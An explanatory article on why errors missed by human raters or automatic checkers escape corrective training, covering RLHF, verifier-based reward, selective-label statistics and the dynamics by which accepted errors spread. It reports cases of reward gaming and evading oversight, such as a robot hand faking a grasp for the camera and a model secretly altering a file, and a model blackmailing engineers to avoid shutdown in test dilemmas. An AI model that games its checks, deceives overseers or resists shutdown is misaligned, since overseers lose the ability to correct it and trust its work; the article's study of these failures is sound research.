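# Overseer Blind Spots: Errors That Never Enter Corrective Training Data

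## How models are corrected, and how an error escapes correction

Developers correct an AI model by having an overseer judge some of its outputs, then training the model on those judgments. The overseer can be a human rater, a team of testers, a suite of software tests, another model, or a combination of these. A mistake the overseer misses produces no correction. Sometimes the overseer approves the mistake, which then enters the training data as an example of good work.

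In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human feedback. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, a program fitted a score to those choices, and the robot learned whatever behavior scored well. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add that the evaluators, who had only the video, sometimes believed that the hand held the ball and gave positive feedback. The robot needed no notion of deceiving people for this to happen, because gripping the ball and hovering in front of it looked the same to the camera and so received the same approval. Somebody noticed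 the error, so the researchers were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### The correction loop

The robot experiment already has every part of the loop that developers use today. The model produces outputs, and an overseer judges some of them. The judgments become corrective data, such as rewritten answers, preferences between two outputs, or numerical rewards. The developers update the model on that data, and the loop starts again. Training methods differ mainly in who judges and what form the judgment takes.

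In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody considers good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT, a language model, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Demonstrations written from scratch aren't strictly corrections, because they don't involve the model's own output. Fine-tuning becomes corrective when the overseer rewrites the model's answers or keeps only the good ones.

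*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the model generates responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. People are too slow to score every response, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a reward model, which learns to predict which of two outputs a human rater would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then used it to score outputs on a dataset of 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which would measure what the developers want. If the raters habitually overlook some kind of error, the reward model learns to overlook it too, including in outputs that no rater has seen. The November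 2026 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still covers this method, alongside newer variants such as direct alignment, which trains on the preferences without a separate reward model.

When answers are definitely right or wrong, a program can replace the rater. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how this usually works. The checker extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and then gives a reward of 1 or 0. This takes little enough compute to run on every output the model generates in training, but the judgment then depends entirely on one program.

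Two other methods each change one part of the loop. Adversarial training changes which outputs the overseer sees. A red team of people or other models searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developers add these failures to the training data with the correct label or a better answer. Critique-assisted rating changes how the rater judges outputs. A critic model points out flaws in an output before the rater decides. The rater's verdict still becomes training data as usual, so the critic helps only when it finds errors the rater would otherwise have approved.

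### Three ways for an error to escape

Some errors escape correction because no overseer sees them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the robot experiments, reports that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This saved human effort, but it also meant that nobody judged the other 99.9%. In the InstructGPT project, raters mostly compared outputs from the model before reinforcement learning and saw much less of what it produced afterwards.

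Rare errors escape correction most easily. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that users call a released model more often, and on more varied inputs, than its testers did. If an error occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a test of 10,000 outputs will miss it about nine times in ten, while ten million uses after release will produce it about a hundred times. To be reasonably sure of getting 500 examples of behavior this rare, Xun and colleagues had to draw 50 million responses to each prompt, which was feasible only because they used a very small model and short responses.

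Training data can also omit an entire type of situation. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of the alignment training for that generation of models consisted of chat-based RLHF data in which the model never used software tools. Any rater would have objected to a transcript of blackmail, but this data gave raters little opportunity to see one.

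An error can also reach the overseer without the evidence that would expose it. The robot hand is the clearest example, and a more expert rater at the same screen would have done no better. Automatic checkers have the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed a checklist was complete. In these cases, it helps to give the overseer more evidence, such as another camera view, more tests or a log of the files that changed.

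Finally, the overseer may see all the relevant information and still not recognize the error. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who can read every line of an attempted proof but lacks the competence to say whether it is correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Automated overseers can fail as badly. Gupta and Joshi report that language models acting as judges have approved a response consisting only of a colon.

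Casper and colleagues class missing evidence as a tractable problem, which better practice within RLHF could address, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental problem. That division seems right for the clear cases, but it is less firm when, for example, a rater has a 300-page log and no time to read it. As they also observe, a rater who is short of time or attention is in much the same position as one who never had the information.

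### Blind spots and random misses

An overseer's catch rate for a kind of error is the share of such errors that it flags when it reviews them. A rater with a 90% catch rate could be missing errors at random, because their attention lapses on one item in ten, or systematically, catching every error except those written in confident prose.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the difference exactly for automatic checkers. Let V be the checker's verdict on an output y to a prompt x, and let V* be the verdict that a perfect checker would give. Errors are random if, once V* is fixed, V no longer depends on x or y. In that case the chance of approval for a wrong output,

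P(V = 1 | x, y, V* = 0),

is the same number for every prompt and every wrong output. Errors are systematic if the chance varies with x and y, for example because the checker approves anything that contains a particular word. A model can learn to produce the word. It cannot learn to produce a lapse of attention.

A blind spot is the extreme case, a kind of error whose catch rate is near zero for a lasting reason, such as the position of a camera, a gap in a test suite or a subject that the rater never studied. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. Its average accuracy could look excellent on a set of problems with small answers, but its catch rate for off-by-one errors on these larger answers will stay at zero until somebody changes the code.

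Adding raters helps separate random misses from systematic ones. If each rater independently misses 10% of errors, two raters both miss 1% and three all miss 0.1%, so a few raters are enough to catch nearly all random misses. But ten raters watching the robot hand through the same camera would all have approved it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute discuss tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that if developers train a model on human approval in such tasks, the remaining errors will resemble the ones people do not spot. Their argument is about the expected effect of optimization, and it depends on the misses having a pattern.

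### A worked example

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct, 100 contain an error of kind A, and 100 contain an error of kind B. It catches 90% of the A errors and 5% of the B errors. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that it never flags a correct output.

| Output | Number | Flagged | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Error A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
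| Error B | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

The two errors are equally common, but A produces 90 corrections and B produces five, a ratio of 18 to 1. Of the 905 approved outputs, 105 are wrong, and 95 of these accepted errors are of kind B. The overseer catches 47.5% of all errors, but this average combines a catch rate of 90% for A with 5% for B.

Sampling makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the overseer can judge only 100 of the outputs, and that these include ten errors of each kind. It will flag about nine A errors. The chance that it flags no B errors, leaving the corrective data with no example of B, is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

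Kind A may also contain a small blind spot of its own. If the overseer missed the ten A errors at random, the next round of judging will probably catch most errors like them. But the ten may all share some feature that the overseer cannot see, and the 90% figure would be the same in either case.

### Not corrected, or rewarded

The effect of the 95 approved B errors depends on how the training method uses approval. If the developers rewrite the flagged outputs, fine-tune the model on the rewrites and discard the other outputs, the 95 errors have no direct effect. The model will go on making error B about as often as before, unless it generalizes from other corrections.

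Suppose instead that the developers fine-tune the model on the approved outputs. More than one in ten of these 905 examples are wrong, so training teaches the model the error.

Reinforcement learning can do either, depending on what else the model generated. One common algorithm, which Gupta and Joshi describe, produces a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

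leaving aside a small constant in the denominator. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely. Take a group of ten in the proportions of the example: eight correct outputs, one A error that the checker rejects and one B error that it approves. The rewards are nine 1s and a single 0, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The A error gets an advantage of −3. The B error gets +0.33, exactly what each correct output gets. Had the checker approved all ten, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have taught the model nothing. The same accepted error thus goes uncorrected in one group and earns a reward in another. Moya and colleagues state the general point in terms of the training objective, which depends only on how often the checker accepts and so makes no distinction between a correct answer and an accepted error. Whether accepted errors then become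 more common depends on further conditions.

Comparisons between outputs have a similar effect. If a rater prefers an unflagged output to a flagged one and otherwise chooses at random, a B error will beat a correct answer 47.5% of the time and an A error 92.5% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices will learn to score B errors far above A errors and only slightly below correct answers.

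The robot hand's error was a rewarded one. OpenAI's agents began by acting at random, so the robot learned its pose in front of the camera during training, through the approval it received. Anthropic considered two explanations for the blackmail in Claude 4 models. Its training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, or the behavior might have come from the earlier pre-training on text and later training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely responsible. When its researchers ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the training had been rewarding the misbehavior, the rate would more likely have risen.

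## Why the overseer's own records cannot show what it missed

The worked example of 1,000 outputs gave the number of errors in advance. In practice, developers would see only 95 flags and 905 approvals, with no mark on the 105 approvals that were mistakes. Cleverer analysis or a longer run of records can recover some kinds of missing data, but mostly can't reveal these mistakes from a single overseer's verdicts.

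### Missing labels

Bail decisions leave a similar gap. The court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The true outcome, or label, is known only for cases that a decision-maker selected, and those cases are not a random sample.

Whether statistics can fill in the missing labels depends on how the decision-maker chose. If cases that look the same in the data are equally likely to be labelled whatever their outcome, the labels are missing at random, and an analyst can use the labelled cases to estimate the rest. If the decision-maker acted on something outside the data that bears on the outcome, such as how a defendant behaved in court, the labels are missing not at random. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) note in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*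 that correcting for this typically requires additional information.

An overseer's approvals are an extreme case of selective labels. If its flags are always right, each flag labels an output as wrong. An approval is not a label, because it shows only that the overseer recognized no error. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of receiving a label. If experts always decide the same way about a group of cases, as an overseer does with the outputs in its blind spot, nobody sees an outcome for that group, and a model trained on the data can only extrapolate to it.

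Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a worrying scan, so they learn little about patients whose scans look normal. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 hypothetical patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan is normal for the other 400, and 40 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients to each whole group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected catch rate is 57%.

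The correction assumes that the 40 patients resemble the other 360 with normal scans. It also depends heavily on a few of them. Five of the 40 had cancer. If only one had, the corrected catch rate would be 87%, and if none had, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100%, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%. If no patient with a normal scan has a biopsy, the formula divides zero by zero, while the uncorrected catch rate is 100% however poor the scan is. The same problem arises in a training run where nobody rechecks approved outputs.

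Experienced researchers overlook the problem too. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Greenes and Begg's review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias the investigators hadn't recognized.

### A model that ranked patients backwards

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes models that were trained on selected cases and had more than a slight loss of accuracy on the others. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who went on to have cardiac catheterization, an invasive test. The models learned to predict which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random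 patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770.

Schubert and colleagues then applied the models to about 66,000 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test. The models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting major cardiovascular events within 30 days, which means the patients they ranked as safer tended to be more likely to have one. Part of the drop could come from the change of outcome from stents to cardiac events. But models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show up on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same patients and outcome, so this can't be the whole explanation.

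The researchers trace the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets an invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG becomes a sign of disease that the ECG doesn't reveal. A model can learn this pattern, which disappears among untested patients. The clearest reversal came from a model trained on unstable angina, a condition that can leave the ECG unchanged. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth it ranked safest had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it ranked most at risk.

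In simulations, the same reversal occurred even when the scores were exactly right for the tested population, so better training on the same patients would not have prevented it. Reweighting the tested cases using the model's inputs didn't prevent it either. Preventing it required weights based on the true chance of being tested, which also depended on information outside those inputs.

A developer who trains an error detector on outputs that raters chose to investigate runs a similar risk if the raters were reacting to something the detector can't see. Schubert and colleagues could discover the reversal because hospital records contained later events for the untested patients. A training log usually has no such follow-up for approved answers.

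### Two worlds with the same record

Moya and colleagues work out exactly what a training log leaves undetermined when the overseer is an automatic checker. As before, V(x, y) is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. The log contains the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and anything that can be computed from them, including every state of the model during training. It contains no other information about which responses are correct.

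Now consider a complete answer key c, which marks every possible response as correct (1) or wrong (0). Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. A key is then compatible with the verdicts whenever

c(x, y) ≤ V(x, y) for every x and y.

Every answer key compatible with the overseer's records marks the rejected responses as wrong, but the keys can differ on any approved response. With 1,000 approved responses, there are 2^1000 possible keys (a 302-digit number), and only one of them is correct.

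The argument needs only three of these keys. We can split the 1,000 approved answers into groups of 800 and 200 and compare three imagined worlds, one for each key, that differ only in which answers are correct.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 800 | correct | correct | wrong |
| Group of 200 | correct | wrong | correct |
| Verdicts in the log | 1,000 approvals | 1,000 approvals | 1,000 approvals |
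| True accuracy of approved answers | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Suppose that developers train a model in two worlds, with the same starting model, random choices and checker. Every answer the checker approves is correct in world A, but one in five is wrong in world B. The first prompt is the same, so the model gives the same response and the checker returns the same verdict. The training update depends only on the response and the verdict, so the two models are still identical afterwards. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two logs are identical despite the difference in errors.

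Any program that tries to detect accepted errors by reading the log must therefore make the same decision in both worlds. If it raises the alarm, it is wrong in world A, and if it stays silent, it is wrong in world B. A program that decides partly at random does no better, because its detection rate always equals its false-alarm rate. For example, if it raises the alarm in 30% of runs in world B, it also does so in 30% of runs in world A.

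Now suppose a reliable source tells the developers that some approved answers are wrong. That rules out world A, but it doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. In world C, every approved answer has the opposite label from the one it has in world B, but the log is the same. Any guess about a particular answer is therefore right in either B or C and wrong in the other. If a program trying to identify accepted errors guesses at random, its chances of error on that answer in the two worlds add up to 1, so its chance of error is at least 50% in one of them.

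The problem remains even without World C, which may seem far-fetched because only 20% of its approved answers are correct. Suppose the developers know that exactly 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. If we exchange the labels of any wrong answer and any correct one, the count is still 200 and the log hasn't changed, but a program that judged both answers correctly before the exchange is now mistaken about both.

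Moya and colleagues prove that the log also can't guarantee that developers can adjust training to make errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. Such an adjustment might have removed the need to find each error. In world B, a successful adjustment has to make the group of 200 less likely without making the group of 800 less likely, and in world C it has to do the reverse. The logs are identical, so any method that relies on the log makes the same adjustment in both worlds, and no adjustment can meet both requirements.

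Knowing the exact number of errors doesn't remove this obstacle. If any 200 of the 1,000 approved answers could be the errors, the adjustment would have to make every possible set of 200 less likely without making any remaining set of 800 less likely. These requirements contradict each other, because averaged over all the sets, the first means that the total probability of the approved answers falls and the second means that it doesn't.

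The result covers a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move from its earlier level, which is useful if that level was low. But the penalty doesn't control the direction, so if the current model makes fewer errors than the earlier one, pulling it back will restore some of them.

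### Why more verdicts do not help

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes estimation, which concerns how accurately a finite sample determines a quantity, from identification, which concerns whether two different truths could produce the same data. Developers usually respond to uncertainty by collecting more data, which improves estimation but can't settle a question of identification.

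More verdicts from the checker cannot identify the errors it accepts. Running it on a million more responses would measure its approval rate very precisely, but each new verdict would be the same under every compatible key. Choosing the new prompts cleverly doesn't help, because the proof already covers queries that depend on all earlier results. The training algorithm doesn't matter either, as long as it uses only what is in the log.

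### What outside knowledge can rule out

Real checkers reject some correct answers, contrary to one of the assumptions behind these results. Dropping that assumption makes the developers' position worse, because rejected answers might then be correct too. This adds to the compatible answer keys and removes none, so worlds A, B and C all remain possible.

The assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the verdicts matters far more. Some compatible keys are absurd. For the judge that approved a lone colon, one compatible key marks the colon as a correct solution, and anyone who reads the response can reject that key. Moya and colleagues state that their theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every compatible key. A monitor may still succeed on a particular task if its designers know something that connects the content of a response to its correctness.

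Logic alone can sometimes reveal an overseer's errors. The mathematics checker that tolerates errors of one on large answers would approve both 12,345 and 12,346 as solutions to the same problem. If the problem has a single answer, at least one approval is a mistake, and a developer can find such pairs without knowing the solution. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) develops a similar idea for errors that two models have in common. When models contradict themselves, the contradictions prove that there are errors, without any labels. In one of the paper's examples, this method detects six errors but misses four others, which look the same as agreement on the truth. Contradictions therefore give only a minimum number of errors. If the model had answered 12,346 every time, the checker's approvals would not have contradicted each other.

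Other kinds of knowledge are closer to assumptions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. If the workers screen out a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. For reports that workers would almost always screen out, the researchers propose treating the workers' judgment as the true label. A model can then learn from cases that would otherwise have no labels. This approach is reasonable if the workers agree because they are right.

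However, the method would certify every error in an overseer's blind spot as correct, because the overseer consistently approves those errors. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that consistency can also come from shared mistaken beliefs, and that observed data alone generally can't show which explanation is right.

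### Overseers with different standards

Different overseers approve different things, and comparing their decisions provides information that no single overseer's log contains. Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to compare an algorithm's predictions with human decisions. Chen and colleagues formalized the idea. The key requirement is that cases are assigned at random, so that all the decision-makers receive similar ones.

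Suppose that three raters each receive 1,000 outputs at random, and that their flags are always right. The first flags 50 outputs, the second 120 and the third 200. Leaving sampling error aside, the three batches contain the same share of errors, so at least 20% of all outputs are wrong. The first rater must then have approved at least about 150 wrong outputs, which nobody could have learned from that rater's log alone. The comparison still sets no upper limit on the error rate, because all three raters might share a blind spot that covers every output they approved.

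An upper limit becomes possible when raters investigate some outputs thoroughly and clear a few of them. Assume that each investigation reveals the truth. If D = 1 means that a rater investigated an output, the results of Chen and colleagues imply that the overall error rate lies between

the largest value, over all raters, of P(D = 1 and the output is wrong)

and

the smallest value, over all raters, of P(D = 1 and the output is wrong) + P(D = 0).

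The error rate is at its lower bound if every output the rater didn't investigate is correct, and at its upper bound if all of them are wrong. If a rater investigates 10% of outputs and finds that half of those are wrong, the error rate is between 5% and 95%. If the rater investigates 60% and finds that a third of those are wrong, the range narrows to between 20% and 60%. Statisticians call this partial identification, and Chen and colleagues prove that such bounds are tight, meaning that the data can't rule out any value between them.

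Getting a single number for the error rate requires a further assumption, that the additional outputs a stricter rater investigates are typical of all outputs. If a strict rater investigates ten percentage points more of the outputs than a lax one and finds four points more errors, this assumption gives an overall error rate of 4/10, or 40%. But raters tend to investigate outputs that look suspicious, so the additional ones probably aren't typical. If the raters' flags are always right, every additional flag is an additional error, and the calculation gives 100% whatever the true rate. Chen and colleagues describe the assumption as often implausible. In their tests on loan data with simulated bank officers, the method based on bounds predicted better than the method based on the exact formula, even when the assumption held.

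A range can be enough to make a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies algorithms for decisions such as granting bail or credit. It gives conditions under which one algorithm is more accurate than another for two groups of people, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Similarly, a developer might be able to establish that one model makes fewer errors than another without knowing either model's error rate.

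If several raters judge the same outputs, their disagreements can reveal more. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces this approach to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who estimated raters' error rates without an answer key. Their method typically assumes that, for a given true answer, raters make mistakes independently. Without independence, the data again give only a range, and narrowing it takes outside evidence about the raters' accuracy. Ten people watching the robot hand through one camera would agree perfectly, and an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that they were almost never wrong.

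### How far the argument applies to human raters

A human rater may approve an answer in the morning and reject the same answer in the afternoon. This inconsistency is useful for finding random misses, because if a rater gives two different verdicts on the same output, one must be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses data in which annotators returned to their own earlier labels and explanations and judged whether these still made sense. The paper counts a label as an error if the annotator later rejected the reasoning behind it. That catches lapses and second thoughts, but a rater who lacks the knowledge to see an error will probably approve it again.

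Randomness in the rater's verdicts doesn't remove the basic ambiguity when each output gets only one verdict. If a rater approves 80% of outputs, it may be that 80% are correct and the rater is always right, or that all are correct and the rater rejects a fifth at random. It may also be that 60% are correct and the rater approves all of those, along with half of the wrong ones, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* proves a related result, that the labels of a single annotator who makes mistakes generally don't determine how well a classifier's stated confidence matches its true accuracy.

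Moya and colleagues state their theorems for approve-or-reject verdicts, but the central step of the proof also covers raters who choose between two outputs. If raters make the same choices in two worlds that differ in which outputs are really better, training will produce the same model in both. A reward model adds no information because it is fitted to those same choices.

The argument is weaker for human raters, mainly because developers know more about them. A rater with a mathematics degree is unlikely to have approved 200 wrong sums in 1,000, so a developer can reasonably dismiss world B for arithmetic. This knowledge comes from the rater's performance on other problems with known answers. It is least reliable for tasks that are new or too hard for anyone to check, because nobody has measured the rater's performance on those.

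Moya and colleagues assume an overseer that stays fixed, but people learn and developers revise their instructions. A rater who has learned to recognize an invented citation is, for statistical purposes, a second overseer with a stricter standard. If that rater rechecks a random sample of old approvals and rejects some, the rejections give a minimum for the errors approved under the earlier standard.

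## What training does to errors that are never penalized

Training never pushes directly against an error that the overseer approves. The error may still become rarer as the model gives more correct answers. It may also stay about as common, or spread until it appears in nearly all of the model's answers. Researchers have observed all three outcomes, and the overseer's average error rate is a poor predictor of which will occur.

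### An equation for the errors' share

Moya and colleagues work out when accepted errors gain ground on correct answers. They assume a checker that stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer. Every response is then a correct answer (G), an accepted error (H) or a rejected answer (N), and the model produces these with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. The approval rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the errors' share of approved answers is q = p_H / p. It is easier to work with the log-odds of an accepted error against a correct answer,

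z = log(p_H / p_G),

which rise whenever q rises and equal zero when an approved answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. For each group, let s be the direction of adjustment that raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. If training always moves the parameters in the direction that raises the approval rate fastest, the log-odds change at the rate

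dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The two terms in the bracket determine whether the errors' share rises or falls, and the factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast it changes. That factor is zero when the checker approves everything or nothing, because there is then no difference in reward to learn from.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Accepted errors earn reward each time they occur, so they contribute to the update in proportion to their share q. The term is never negative and grows with q, which creates a feedback loop.

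The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage. The difference s_G − s_N is the adjustment developers want from training, which favors correct answers over rejected ones. Leakage is positive if this adjustment also favors accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose correct answers tend to have fuller explanations than rejected ones, and accepted errors have the fullest explanations. Training the model to explain more would then favor accepted errors most. If the adjustment favors correct answers over accepted errors, leakage is negative and works against hack bias.

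The errors' share therefore grows when

q > − leakage / ‖s_H − s_G‖².

This condition describes the direction of change at one moment. Both sides of the condition shift as the model changes, so a share that is growing now may stop growing later.

### The simplest case

Imagine a single prompt with three possible answers, one from each group. The model has a separate adjustable score, called a logit, for each answer, and the probability of an answer is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum for all three. The bracket then simplifies to 2q − 1, and the equation becomes

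dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

Let correct answers have probability 0.30, accepted errors 0.10 and rejected answers 0.60. Training raises the logit of each approved answer at a rate equal to its probability times 1 − p, which gives 0.18 for the correct answer and 0.06 for the error. The logit of the rejected answer falls at a rate of 0.24. Weighted by probability, the average change is

0.30 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.06 − 0.60 × 0.24 = −0.084.

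An answer becomes more likely if its logit's rate of change is above this average. The error's probability rises at a rate of 0.10 × (0.06 + 0.084) = 0.0144, and the correct answer's at 0.30 × (0.18 + 0.084) = 0.0792. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. The model makes the error more and more often. But the error's share of approved answers falls, because the correct answer's probability rises 5.5 times as fast and started only three times as high.

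The reverse happens if we swap the first two probabilities.

| | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answer | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of accepted error | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Initial change in correct answer | +0.0792 | +0.0144 |
| Initial change in accepted error | +0.0144 | +0.0792 |
| Initial change in approval rate | +0.0936 | +0.0936 |
| Errors' share of approved answers | 25%, falling | 75%, rising |

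When the checker approves two different answers, training favors the one with a share above one half. The checker rewards both equally, but the model produces that answer more often, so it receives more reward in total. The approval rate rises equally fast whichever answer training favors, so a developer who watches only that rate can't tell the two cases apart.

In the second case, correct answers still become more common at first. Once few rejected answers are left to displace, accuracy can start to fall while approval is still rising. For example, when the probabilities are 0.20 for the correct answer, 0.70 for the error and 0.10 for the rejected answer, the probability of the error rises at a rate of 0.0182 and that of the correct answer falls at a rate of 0.0048.

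### Why shared parameters change the result

A language model uses the same parameters to produce all its responses, with no separate logit for each complete answer, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely also changes the others. The tipping point can therefore be anywhere, or may not exist.

In an extreme case, the model has one parameter, which controls how fully it explains its answers. Rejected answers have an explanation score of 0, correct answers 1 and accepted errors 2. Approved answers have higher scores than rejected ones, so training increases the parameter. The bracket in the growth equation is now 1 + q, which is positive whatever the errors' share. With the same starting probabilities as before (0.30, 0.10 and 0.60), the log-odds rise at a rate of 0.30, whereas with separate logits they fell at 0.12. If the checker makes the same mistakes but correct answers score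 2 and accepted errors 1, the bracket is q − 2, and the errors' share falls even if nearly every approved answer is wrong.

Moya and colleagues found in simulations of simple decision tasks that accuracy could decline even when errors began as less than half of approved answers. Accuracy improved when errors began at 10%, improved for a while and then declined when they began at 30%, and declined throughout when they began at 50%.

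They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence by following a set of rules. The checker compared only the last two digits with the right answer. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first taught the model to produce a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. With separate logits for accepted errors and correct answers, the even split between them would not have changed. This error was unusually easy to learn, however, because the same habit of copying worked on every prompt.

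### Why random misses do less harm

Suppose that a checker approves each wrong answer with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b, regardless of what the answer contains. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − a − b.

Gupta and Joshi explain why J matters more than the error rates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so any reward that every answer receives cancels out. If a checker approves a fifth of wrong answers at random and rejects no correct ones, J is 0.8. The training signal is weaker than a perfect checker would give, but it still favors correct answers. At J = 0 the model gets no signal about which answers are correct, and below zero training favors wrong answers.

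J also starts at 0.8 if the checker approves a fifth of wrong answers because they contain a particular word, but J falls as the model learns to use that word.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Reversing a random 10% of individual rewards, instead of all the rewards for some questions, lowered another model's score by three to five percentage points. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when developers stop training after a fixed number of steps or penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version.

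### Faults injected into a checker

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic misses by damaging a perfect checker in different ways. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose a difficulty at which two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, began with about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% after training with the undamaged checker. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training with some of the damaged checkers.

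| What the checker wrongly approved | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker missed errors at random, it mainly delayed learning, but when it approved near-misses, learning plateaued. By about step 50, the models had learned to give roughly correct answers, and the checker was approving almost every wrong answer. Exactly correct answers earned no more reward than near-misses, so there were hardly any differences in reward left to learn from.

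The two keywords had very different effects, although the rule was the same. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, which they couldn't run, and made up its output, because the reward also reinforced whatever tends to accompany the word.

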